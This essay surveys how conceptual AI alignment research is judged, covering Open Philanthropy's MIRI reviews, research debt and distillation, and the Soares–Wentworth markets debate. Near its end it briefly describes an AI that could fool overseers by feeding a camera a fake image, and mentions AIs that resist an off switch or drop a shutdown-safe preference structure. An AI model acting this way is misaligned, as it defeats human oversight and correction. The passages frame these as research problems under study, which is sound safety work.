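# Research debt and distillation in judging conceptual AI alignment work

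## What is conceptual alignment work, and why is it hard to judge?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they become more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of the field works on existing models: researchers look for a bad behaviour, change the training, and measure whether the behaviour has gone. This would mostly solve the problem if all misbehaviour were easy to detect. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* starts from this easy case, and expresses approval of how current models behave but great worry about future ones.

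Conceptual alignment work is research that produces an argument, a definition, a framework or a theorem rather than a measured result on a model. One reason some researchers do it is that nobody can test systems that don't exist yet. A definition of agency, for example, states what separates a system that pursues goals from one that only reacts. An impossibility argument might prove that no forecaster can match its best adviser when it learns the right answers after longer and longer delays. A theory of how minds form concepts might predict whether a machine will divide the world into the same objects that people do.

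Few people can tell whether a piece of conceptual alignment work is good, and those few often disagree. One proposed remedy is distillation, which means reworking a research idea until other people can understand it. (This is unrelated to distillation in machine learning, which means training one model on another's outputs.) How much distilling research could help depends on why the work is hard to judge.

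### Work without a score

The forum writer adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, urged the field to distinguish two kinds of work. Conceptual research means clearing up confusions about notions such as deception or power-seeking and looking for ways around the problems that arise. Applied research means testing those ideas by experiment and adapting existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment questions. adamShimi argues that the field needs both, and admits to having mistakenly called only one of them "real" alignment research in conversation.

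Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, they rely mainly on a clear metric. The standard example is a language model's prediction error on internet text, but some alignment work fits too, such as lowering the rate at which a model flatters its users. Ordinary experimental science has no single metric, but researchers can test a theory's predictions against new experiments, and readers can check the proofs in mathematical work. People evaluate conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, and they never find out whether the view they reach is right. Carlsmith compares this research to philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer than in physics.

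Alignment work can stop being conceptual once researchers find a way to test it. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include several 2018 proposals for helping people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check unaided, and researchers have since found ways to test some ideas of that sort. But somebody had to decide whether the proposals deserved attention before the tests were possible.

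The boundary with normal science is also blurry because normal science depends heavily on conceptual progress too, as one reader objected in a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The reader gave the example of looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb various neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. Someone has to work out what each number is a measurement of. Formal proof removes only part of the difficulty of judging conceptual work. Carlsmith treats it as a way out, and it does settle whether an argument is valid, but a reader can check every line of a proof and still not know whether the theorem was worth proving.

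### What readers use instead

People still have to choose what to read, fund and build on, so they use substitutes for judging the work directly. The easiest to use is the author's reputation. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Reputation is evidence about the process, because someone who has done careful work before is probably trying to do so again. It doesn't help people judge a newcomer's work, and it does little to help them recognize a respected author's occasional bad idea.

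In most sciences, a journal or conference would add a second opinion. Machine-learning venues almost never publish conceptual alignment research, as adamShimi pointed out, so much of it appears on the AI Alignment Forum, a website that opened in 2018. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The only feedback a post reliably gets is votes, and a vote total doesn't distinguish readers who worked through the argument from those who just liked the introduction. *An alignment journal* (2026), which describes plans for a new journal, calls the feedback in such informal venues "extremely uneven and illegible".

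Deferring to a few experts is a more serious substitute, and funders use it heavily. But it requires non-experts to know who the experts are, and in this field the experts disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith's question, "according to who?", therefore applies to talk of research at the level of the top human experts.

Last, a reader can wait and see whether other people build on the work. This is probably the best of the four methods, because a person who builds on an idea has to use it for something. But it is also the slowest, and in a small community the people who build on an idea may be the same people who voted for it.

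### Correct, new, important

A judge of conceptual work has to decide whether it is correct, whether it is new, and whether it matters for alignment. It is correct if the conclusion follows and the definition captures what it is supposed to capture. Work that seems new may repeat an idea that a neighbouring field had decades ago under another name. The work matters for alignment if knowing it would make AI safer.

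A wrong idea can still matter, and a correct one can be old or beside the point, more often than one might expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an example of a wrong idea that mattered in an email that appears in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). Stuart Armstrong had proposed a scheme called "utility indifference" to address the danger that an AI with an off switch poses to whoever holds the switch. The scheme "completely failed to work", but Yudkowsky still counted it as a good deal of progress because people had previously treated the danger as a joke and could now see an open problem.

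Better explanation could plausibly help readers most in judging correctness, because they can challenge steps that an author has spelled out. It could also help them judge novelty when it describes the idea in the terms of a field where the idea may already exist. It can only partly help them judge importance, because it can show how a theorem would lead to safer AI but can't settle whether future AI will be the kind that the argument assumes.

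Work is *evaluable* if its author has stated it in a way that lets another competent reader find out, with reasonable effort, whether it is correct and whether it matters. Work is *legible* to an audience if that audience can understand it, so it may be legible to peers, for example, but not to funders or policymakers.

### A funder tries to find out

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had to decide how much money to give to work of this kind. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, was working on Agent Foundations, an effort to find a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Open Philanthropy explained that relatively few people clearly had the context to evaluate MIRI's work, because its priorities were unusual and the work often fitted no academic subfield. So it created a review process from scratch. MIRI submitted five results from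 the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) took part, along with seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the process ended with a day-long meeting.

The funder left correctness and novelty mainly to outside subject specialists, and importance for alignment to advisers who already thought about alignment. The program officer, Nick Beckstead, described this division in an email that Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted. The outside reviewers would assess the reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding how to reason with limited computation. The advisers would say whether the results advanced MIRI's own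 agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

Nine of the reviews, covering three papers, are public in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviewers disagree most sharply about a paper on prediction with late feedback. Its forecaster guesses a series of outcomes, is penalized for each error, and learns each outcome only after a delay. MIRI's researchers wanted a model of a machine that predicts the results of ever longer computations, so they let the delays grow without limit. They showed that no method can then guarantee doing about as well as the best of a set of experts. One reviewer explained briefly that if outcome *n* takes about exp(*n*) steps to arrive, then by step *T* the forecaster has seen only about log *T* outcomes, far too few to tell which expert to follow. The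 paper's main positive result is that if one of the experts already makes the best possible guess from the available evidence, some algorithm's penalties will converge to that expert's.

One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that a junior professor or postdoc would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two for a formally correct write-up. One reviewer knew of no other work on unbounded delays. The other listed nine papers and theses on delayed feedback, some of which MIRI's researchers had missed, and noted that an existing theorem allowed for unbounded delays of a milder sort. That reviewer agreed, though, that these particular results had not appeared before.

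The most useful exchange was about correctness. The reviewer with the reading list found that the proof of a central lemma applied an inequality that holds for fixed quantities to a random one. As written, the proof did not establish the result, although the reviewer suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. The second outside reviewer complained more generally of hand-waving, and the adviser who reviewed the paper called its technical quality reasonable. Soares had said before the reviews that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. He now conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications on two of the objections. The review did find the flaw in the proof, but this took a reader with exactly the right background, and a second specialist did not find the same problems.

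Opinions of the prose varied too. The paper "Inductive Coherence" asks how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. For example, a sensible probability that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 is about one in ten, but classical probability theory requires zero or one because the digit is already fixed. An adviser found the paper "significantly better written than the average paper I review for conferences". One outside reviewer found it clear, and the other wanted an abstract that stated the main result. But good writing was not enough to make the paper evaluable, because all three lacked a convincing reason to care about the result. The first outside reviewer could not see why these properties were the right ones to ask for, and the second thought the case for practical relevance was too weak. The adviser noted that the paper never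 suggests it is about safety, and listed "I haven't understood this result and have misjudged it" among the ways the work might yet prove relevant.

The third paper was the strongest technically. It builds machinery inside a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs, to let a logical system reason about systems much like itself. The long-term aim is software that can verify its own successor. The outside specialist called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Both advisers said they lacked the expertise to judge its technical merit. One still rated it less promising than usual as safety research, expecting future AI to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

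By Soares's account, part of that objection was a misunderstanding. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest formal setting in which to study a reasoner that lacks the time to work everything out, not because it expected advanced AI to be a theorem prover. A better introduction to the paper might have explained this. But rewriting the paper would not resolve the two disagreements that Soares thought lay beneath the objection: how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI comes first.

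His reply contains smaller examples of the same mixture. A reviewer asked why the late-feedback paper ignored the simplest standard algorithm. Soares answered that its third section constructs an example on which that algorithm fails, so the explanation was in the paper and an expert had missed it. Another complaint was that the method in "Inductive Coherence" takes doubly exponential time. To Soares, that mainly showed that the method was computable, which he counted as progress because the existing ideals of inductive reasoning are not. He also found neither paper compelling alone. He was interested in the tension between them, because one method respected logical relations between statements, the other learned statistical patterns, and the simple versions could not be combined. A reviewer given only one of the papers was unlikely to see that.

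Soares had predicted most of this. He gave outside reviews of "Inductive Coherence" a 60% chance of being "meh" and 20% each of being "good" or "bad", and he expected readers to say that the mathematics was right but the problem was hard to make sense of. According to Open Philanthropy's record, MIRI thought that reviewers without time for much more discussion would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that is right, a lukewarm review is weak evidence about the value of the work. But this view is also convenient for a grant applicant, and Open Philanthropy had no independent way to test it.

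The overall verdict was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided on $500,000. Its reasons included the uncertainty of its own assessment and MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy expected to need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, among other possibilities,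 to renew the grant after two years.

### One reader changes the sum

The funder renewed its support about a year later, in October 2017, recommending $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier annual rate. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), was a very positive review of "logical induction" by a single machine-learning researcher. Logical induction is a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, learning from patterns while respecting logic. It grew out of MIRI's attempts to combine the two papers that reviewers had found unexciting. It had also been the fifth result in the 2016 review, but only Dewey and Christiano assessed it then, from an in-person presentation, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

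By 2017 there was a paper to read, which must have helped, but Open Philanthropy put more emphasis on the researcher who read it. This researcher was interested in AI safety and was rated as outstanding both by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and by the machine-learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met all three conditions to a comparable extent and was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It added that it would not normally make such a grant on this basis alone, and that it worried less about seeming to over-endorse one group now that it had funded more groups in the area. The balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical, but it judged that the case for MIRI's research having a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable had become "much more robust".

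This was careful deference to an expert, with the reasoning made public. The grant page gives the reviewer's standing and verdict but not the technical argument behind the verdict, so another donor who wanted to check the judgement would have had to start again with the paper. Further grants followed in 2019 ($2,652,500 over two years) and 2020 ($7,703,750). A committee investigated the 2019 grant, according to Open Philanthropy (2019).

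## What is research debt, and when is it worth paying off?

Christopher Olah, one of the four technical advisers in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, co-wrote *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) the following year to explain why research is so hard to follow. The essay compares reaching the frontier of a subject to climbing a mountain. Each researcher who gets to the top adds a few stones, which makes the climb longer for the next person. People expect the climb to be hard and take some pride in it, but Olah and Carter think it could be massively easier if more people wrote outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks. They call this missing work *research debt*, after the "technical debt" that programmers build up by writing software quickly and leaving problems for later. Their main example is mathematics and they don't discuss alignment, but writers on the alignment forums have since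 adopted their vocabulary.

The debt takes four forms. *Poor exposition* means that an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader struggles to understand it. *Undigested ideas* still lack the analogies and ways of thinking that would make them easy. *Bad abstractions and notation* persist because a field often gets stuck with its first formalism, such as the convention in physics that an object with extra electrons is negative. *Noise* means that there are too many papers and no easy way to filter them, so readers have to work hard to get even a one-sentence account of a paper. Olah and Carter think experts mostly experience research debt as noise.

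A better writer can fix poor exposition without changing the idea, but an undigested idea has no clear version yet, so somebody has to invent one. Olah and Carter therefore deny that distillation is just polish. They argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They cite *On proof and progress in mathematics*, a 1993 essay in which the mathematician William Thurston gives some examples. Mathematicians now say "group" where they once spoke of "a system of substitutions" that met a list of conditions, and "manifold" replaced a description that ran through ten determinants. Thurston isn't sure that experts gained any insight from the new words, but the words made insight much easier to pass on.

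If distillation is this hard, one person can't clear a field's debt by writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. The field also can't hand the job to people who don't understand the research deeply. The people who could distil an idea are largely the people who could be having new ones, so distillation takes time away from new research, which is a particular problem in a small field.

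### Who does the work of understanding

Olah and Carter also describe research debt as an accumulation of missing interpretive labour, the effort it takes to get an idea from one person to another. Author and readers can split this effort in different ways. An author can work so hard on an explanation that readers never notice the difficulty, or do the minimum and leave them to struggle.

The term "interpretive labour" comes from the anthropologist David Graeber. In *Dead zones of the imagination* (2012), he argued that people who can fall back on force don't need to understand the people beneath them, so their subordinates do most of the understanding. When something goes badly wrong in a restaurant kitchen, for example, the boss blames the new employee and leaves the staff to work out what really happened. Elizabeth Van Nostrand applied the idea to everyday communication in *Interpretive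 Labor* (2015), on the blog Aceso Under Glass. Newcomers to a field can absorb its jargon, or experts can slow down and explain it. Van Nostrand thought that, with few exceptions, the lower-status person does more of this labour. One example was programmers who insist that their code documents itself.

Olah and Carter discuss the trade-off between the effort of explaining an idea and the effort of understanding it, but say little about status. Status probably matters in conceptual alignment work. A reader may spend a weekend on a confusing post by a well-known researcher but give up on an equally confusing one by a stranger after two paragraphs. If so, poorly explained work makes people rely even more on reputation, because unknown researchers don't get the careful reading that might have earned them a reputation.

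Van Nostrand added a correction in 2018 because the original post had mixed up cases where understanding closes the whole gap between two people with cases where a problem remains after one has understood the other correctly. The distinction also applies to the objection to MIRI's theorem-prover paper, in which Soares found both a misunderstanding and a deeper disagreement.

### A field that emptied

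Thurston's essay gives a well-known example of how poor explanation can harm a field. He began his career in foliations, the geometry of dividing a space into layers. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems and wrote them up in what he calls a conventional, formidable style, relying on background that few readers shared. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay out of it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believes plenty of interesting questions remained. But his papers had made the subject hard to enter, and newcomers saw little credit left to earn.

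In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. Every couple of months he sent notes from his graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he tried to put his real thoughts into them. He was also slow to publish proofs he already had, so that other people could find their own. This time the field thrived, although the notes were still hard to follow. Readers told him that they were beautiful, but that a seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section.

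The contrast is suggestive, but Thurston both explained more and left more credit for others, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the explaining alone. He was also defending himself in the essay. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who cite the essay often forget that it answered a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of "extraordinary power" should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. They also suspected that his analysis might fit other sciences better than mathematics, because those sciences have much weaker tools for establishing that a result is reliable. That reason would also apply to conceptual alignment work, which has weaker tools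 than most fields.

### Counting the hours

Olah and Carter express the trade-off as a formula. If an author spends *a* hours on an explanation and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours understanding it, the total time is *a* + *bN* hours. The author's hours stay the same however many people read it. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

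Suppose an author can write up an idea in two ways (the numbers are illustrative). Draft A takes the author 10 hours and each reader 8. Draft B takes the author 60 hours and each reader 3. B takes 50 more hours to write and saves each reader 5, so with 10 readers, both drafts take the same total time.

| Readers | Total for draft A | Total for draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 hours | 72 hours |
| 10 | 90 hours | 90 hours |
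| 40 | 330 hours | 180 hours |

With 40 readers, an author who chooses draft A saves 50 hours but adds 200 hours to the readers' work. "Debt" is a slightly odd word for this, because the author never has to repay the time. The same is true of technical debt in software. In *Managing Technical Debt*, Allman writes that programmers can usually shift the burden of their shortcuts to other people, and he calls this perhaps the most pernicious difference from financial debt.

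The totals also assume that everyone who starts reading a draft finishes it. A reviewer with five hours to spare can finish draft B but not draft A, which matters a lot to anyone who wants the work judged. Minimizing total hours would also favor an explanation that nobody read. Suppose that draft A has 4 readers and draft B has 40. B then takes more than four times as many hours in total (180 against 42), but fewer than half as many for each person who understands the idea (4.5 against 10.5).

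Reading time also depends on who is reading. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but slow to explain to topologists. An author who wants outside specialists to check alignment research may therefore have to write a different explanation from the one colleagues would understand fastest.

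Similar arithmetic explains why fields fragment. If everyone in a field of *N* people writes up one idea a year and reads everyone else's, each person spends *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) hours a year on this, so every new member makes more work for all the others. With 200 hours a year each, the field can hold 24 people if they write like draft A and 47 if they write like draft B. Beyond that size, researchers specialize to limit their reading, and it becomes harder for them to build on each other's work. Rough notes are still a sensible way for a very small group to communicate. With only 60 hours each, a field that writes like draft A can hold seven people, but in a field that writes like draft B, writing takes all 60 hours and leaves no time to read.

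### When there are few readers

Some conceptual alignment agendas have very few researchers. The *Natural abstractions* page on Shallow Review, a website that catalogues alignment research, estimates that 1 to 10 full-time workers pursue the agenda of that name, which studies whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a researcher put the average agent foundations group that year at 2 people. By contrast, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a rough figure of more than 500 people for iterative alignment, the practice of adjusting existing models by optimizing their outputs.

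The number of workers is only a rough guide to the number of readers, since students, funders and people on related agendas also read this work. But if an agenda has about as many close readers as workers, one at the top of the 1-to-10 range would only just break even on draft B. An idea with 500 readers would save 2,450 hours.

The estimate of 60 hours for Draft B may also be too low. Olah and Carter say that distilling an idea can take as much effort as discovering it, which weakens their case for distillation here. If a thorough distillation took 400 hours and still cut each reader's time from 8 hours to 3, it would need 78 readers to save as much time as the extra work took.

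So if an agenda has only a handful of readers, a good explanation may never save them as much time as it took to write. It would have to be justified by better judgement of the work or by new readers. Better judgement could easily be worth more than the hours spent on the explanation. For example, Open Philanthropy based its larger grant to MIRI in 2017 mainly on one researcher's review of logical induction. Whether or not that researcher was right, the value of helping another competent person judge the work had little to do with saving reading time. Judgement may also become scarcer. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, a group that works on natural abstractions expects that if it has to hand some research to AI, human understanding will mostly be the bottleneck, because people will have to tell "slop from actual progress".

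New readers can be valuable for a similar reason, if some of them can find mistakes or continue the work. They also protect an agenda against the loss of its founder. Allman describes having only one person who understands part of a system as a kind of technical debt, because everyone eventually moves on. An agenda that exists mainly in one researcher's head has the same problem.

### Is a bad idea worth explaining?

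Most research ideas probably deserve to be dropped, and spending 60 hours explaining every one of them would be a waste. So leaving an idea unexplained may not create a debt.

Programmers have had a similar argument about code. Ward Cunningham, who came up with the debt metaphor while working on financial software, favoured some borrowing. In his 1992 report, quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, he warned of danger only when programmers don't repay the debt. Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives an example of when they should repay it. A feature that ought to take four days takes six because the program has a confusing structure, and the extra two days are interest on the debt. Cleaning up the structure first would take five days, so one feature would take nine days instead of six, but three features would take 17 instead of 18.

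Fowler also points out that the metaphor breaks down because interest on a bank loan builds up over time, while bad code slows programmers down only when they have to work on it. They can leave messy code alone if nobody needs to change it. Allman relays a related observation from the software engineer Steve McConnell that debt becomes more attractive near the end of a system's life, because shutting the system down cancels all of it.

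This reasoning doesn't account for the time readers spend on abandoned ideas. Programmers usually know which parts of a program they still use, but readers have to understand an idea at least roughly before they know that they can ignore it. Olah and Carter call this problem noise. A bad idea takes time from everyone who stops to evaluate it, even if they all reject it.

An author can reduce that burden without spending 60 hours. A one-page summary of the claim, why it would matter and where it is most likely to fail would let many readers decide whether to read further. The full explanation can wait until people start to use the idea. Fowler similarly recommends that programmers clean up code a little each time they add a feature, so that most of the effort goes into the parts they change most often. But a short summary of research may not expose a subtle error, and readers may drop a good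 idea because its author summarized it badly.

It is harder to decide when someone should write the full explanation. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose a rule for a related problem, the backlog of unchecked contributions that builds up when researchers work with AI. In their view, a speculative idea can stay unverified as long as people can see that it is provisional, and the debt begins only when somebody uses the idea to support another claim or a decision. At that point, they argue, an accountable person should either have the idea checked or explicitly accept the risk.

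Checking an idea differs from explaining it, since a clear idea can be wrong and a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands. Still, the rule carries over fairly well. A new definition of agency can stay rough while its author tests it. Once another research agenda builds on the definition, or a funder pays for more work like it, other people have reason to want a proper explanation.

Writing should still be clear in the meantime. Cunningham wanted code to reflect its programmers' current understanding, however partial, so that they could later see what they had been thinking and revise it. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he complains that many bloggers took him to mean that programmers could write code badly now and fix it later. A researcher can apply Cunningham's approach in ten hours by writing plainly about a half-formed idea and leaving its gaps visible.

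### Who would pay for the explaining

Olah and Carter considered the cynical explanation that distillers are scarce because researchers want their work to look difficult. They thought this motive exists but isn't the main problem. In their view, good researchers mostly don't find distillation worth the time it would take away from new results. Many other people would like to distil research, but they lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because research communities don't see the work as a real contribution. The essay appeared in *Distill*, a journal meant to help change this.

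Some evidence from outside machine learning supports their account. Thurston thought that mathematicians' emphasis on credit for theorems held mathematics back because it undervalued everything else that helps people understand. Lucy Keer, who left physics after finishing a thesis, wrote in the Drossbucket blog post *Research debt, double distilled* that distillers tend to disappear quickly from places that reward only new results. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), which draws on 28,680 code comments and interviews with 11 practitioners, describes a similar pattern in scientific programs. Questionable scientific assumptions build up in the code because researchers are pursuing scientific goals, and they put off fixing it for the same reason. That fits Olah and Carter's view that researchers neglect distillation because they are busy, not because they have something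 to hide.

The account fits conceptual alignment work less well. Much of this work earns little academic credit, whether it presents a new theory or explains an old one, and forum readers can vote for either. A commenter on Keer's post claimed that when several people discover the same thing, the one who explains it best gets the fame. If this happens at all, it could well happen on forums.

But votes don't pay salaries, and researchers who depend on a few funders have more reason to explain their work to those funders than to everyone else. MIRI at first did this with logical induction. Olah and Carter mention in a note that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than the public one, often because they couldn't publish it in the traditional way. This part of their account may fit alignment best. Arb Research's 2025 review covered every post on the Alignment Forum but left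 out private documents and chat servers, where researchers also exchange ideas.

Research debt could take fairly little work to clear when somebody's private notes already contain a better version of an idea. Keer suggests polishing any half-decent notes on a poorly explained topic and putting them online. That would take far less time than distilling the idea from scratch, and even with only four readers, an agenda's notes might save as much time as they took to polish.

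## How does explaining an idea help someone judge it?

Many conceptual claims are hard to judge because it is unclear what would make them false. A distiller can help by splitting a claim into parts and deciding whether each part is a definition, a theorem, a conjecture or an intuition. Each of these needs a different kind of check. The distiller then writes down what each part assumes, looks for the smallest example in which it should hold, and asks what would refute it.

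A claim by John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, shows how much these steps can matter. In a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wentworth argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than agents. Soares continued the argument with him the next morning and later wrote up both conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares wrote all the lines and made up the examples, but Wentworth confirmed that the dialogue didn't seriously misrepresent him.

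In this debate, an agent is a system that acts as if it gives every outcome a score (its utility) and tries to get the highest one. Theorists often argue that capable systems must behave like this because others could exploit them if they didn't. For example, someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original fruit and three pennies less. Wentworth pointed out that a system can resist such exploitation without being an agent. An agent must also never pass up a sure gain, and he thought markets often pass one up.

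His claim comes apart into roughly four pieces.

| Part of the claim | Kind of statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can't be drained of resources and never passes up a sure gain | Definition | A system that fits the description but clearly isn't an agent |
| A market can pass up a sure gain if its traders can only accept or refuse each offer | Theorem | A mistake in the proof |
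| Markets of very capable traders will pass up sure gains too | Conjecture | A way for such traders to collect the gain |
| Studying markets will teach us about human values and AI | Intuition | Nothing decisive, at least for now |

The theorem is fine. The trouble turned out to lie in the step from the theorem to the conjecture.

### Alice, Bob and the alien

In Soares's smallest example, an alien offers a market of two traders a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. The market accepts a deal only if both traders agree, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers the reverse, in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have been $2 richer. Nobody can drain money from this market, because each trader refuses any deal that loses them money, but the market has passed up a sure gain. So far the example supports Wentworth.

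But when the first offer arrives, Bob can promise Alice $2 of his $3 if she accepts. Both then gain $1, even without the second offer.

Suppose they can't pay each other, but they know that the alien will make only one of the two offers, with equal probability. They can then sign a contract in advance to accept whichever one comes. Each has an even chance of gaining $3 or losing $1, for an average gain of $1. Soares thinks that some traders would accept either offer even without a contract, because they would follow what he calls logical decision theory, in which people choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do.

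The theorem therefore assumes that traders can't make deals with each other, and the slogan about markets and agents leaves this assumption out. Once someone states it, it is hard to believe that very capable traders would satisfy it, because they would have good reason to find a way around it.

Soares's dialogue includes a slightly harder version that uses goods instead of money. In the first deal, Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. If they accept both deals, Alice ends up with two extra peppers and Bob with nothing extra, so Alice has to give Bob a pepper for him to benefit too. Wentworth objected that the traders' utilities alone can't determine how to split the gain, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Soares agreed that the traders also need some idea of what each of them considers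 fair, but he didn't think this was a demanding requirement.

In a separate review of Wentworth's research, Soares said that much of the hard work of evaluating a technical claim is working on the abstract version until you have a specific minimal example, which makes the error clear. He hadn't seen anyone else do this with Wentworth's claims, and he thought the alignment community did too little of this work. He also admitted that he had failed to get the point across the first few times, when he put it abstractly. If Wentworth, who knew the subject as well as anyone, needed the example, other readers probably would too.

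### Checking the explainer

Concrete examples also expose the explainer's own mistakes, as one does in the dialogue. Soares wants to show that two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer, depending on who owns what. In his example, one mushroom trades for three peppers. Alice's utility is log₁₀(peppers) + log₁₀₀(mushrooms), so she cares more about peppers. Bob's utility has the bases swapped, so he cares more about mushrooms. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. By Soares's calculation, Alice accepts if she owns nearly everything, but Bob refuses if he does.

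This can't be right, because a trader who is content to keep her mushrooms at three peppers each wouldn't sell them for two and a half. Soares takes the slope of log₁₀(*p*) to be ln 10/*p*, when it is 1/(*p* ln 10). This error swaps the two traders' holdings. At these prices Alice should own six peppers for every mushroom and Bob one and a half. If each has 20,000 mushrooms in the case where they own nearly everything, both refuse the offer.

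The example is easy to fix. If the offer rises to 60,000 peppers, Alice accepts and Bob still refuses, so Soares's point holds. A reader can find both the mistake and the fix with a calculator, but would have nothing to check if given only the general statement that markets have hidden internal states.

### What the example settled

Soares admitted that he had sometimes said "you can't pump money out of it" when he also meant that the system takes sure gains. Wentworth gave up the claim that capable agents can't combine into a larger agent, but still thought that markets might describe most existing systems, including humans, better than agents do. His reason was that the parts of these systems often coordinate badly. The pancreas and the thalamus don't negotiate side deals over energy, for example, and people in real financial markets coordinate badly too. Soares accepted that many existing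 systems are bad at taking sure gains but didn't see why it mattered much for alignment. Wentworth thought it mattered a lot, because he hoped to learn about human values from such systems. They left that disagreement unresolved.

Neither of them did much with the result for over a year. Then the philosopher Elliott Thornley entered a contest with a proposal for building AI that people can shut down. It relied on incomplete preferences, meaning the AI has no preference between some outcomes, even when one of them becomes slightly better. A market that refuses both of the alien's deals has preferences of this kind. If such systems can always gain by filling in the missing preferences, an AI might do so and lose the property that made it safe.

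Wentworth now had a reason to work out Soares's argument properly, which he did with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David share a pizza. If they swap mushroom for anchovy, John loses one unit of utility and David gains two. If they then swap anchovy for pepperoni, David loses one and John gains two. Each vetoes the swap he dislikes, so they keep mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni, unless somebody offers to swap mushroom for pepperoni directly. The alien's offers have the same structure, and a contract to give up both vetoes solves the problem.

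Unlike Alice and Bob, David will lose more than he gains from the contract if people offer pepperoni for anchovy much more often than anchovy for mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make each promise apply only with some probability, chosen so that the pair expect to eat anchovy as often as before. The overall effect is less mushroom and more pepperoni.

They set out the main claim, a stronger subclaim and the steps of the argument separately, and listed places where it might fail, such as when the two traders expect different offers. This gave Thornley specific points to dispute. He argued in the comments that the result depends on a short-sighted rule in which each side vetoes any immediate loss. He said an agent could instead look ahead and avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every measure and better by one. Such an agent would swap mushroom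 for anchovy because it could foresee the later trade for pepperoni, and its preferences could stay incomplete. Wentworth replied that real agents often don't know which trades are coming, and Thornley answered that they could work with probabilities. Wentworth and Thornley hadn't reached agreement, but by this point they were arguing about a specific assumption in the model.

### A game of proposals and failures

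The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, built a research method around this kind of attack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that feeds the camera a picture of the diamond looks just as good as one that stops a thief. The AI's predictor presumably has information that distinguishes the two plans, since it had to work out what would happen in order to predict the video. The problem is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer honestly when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

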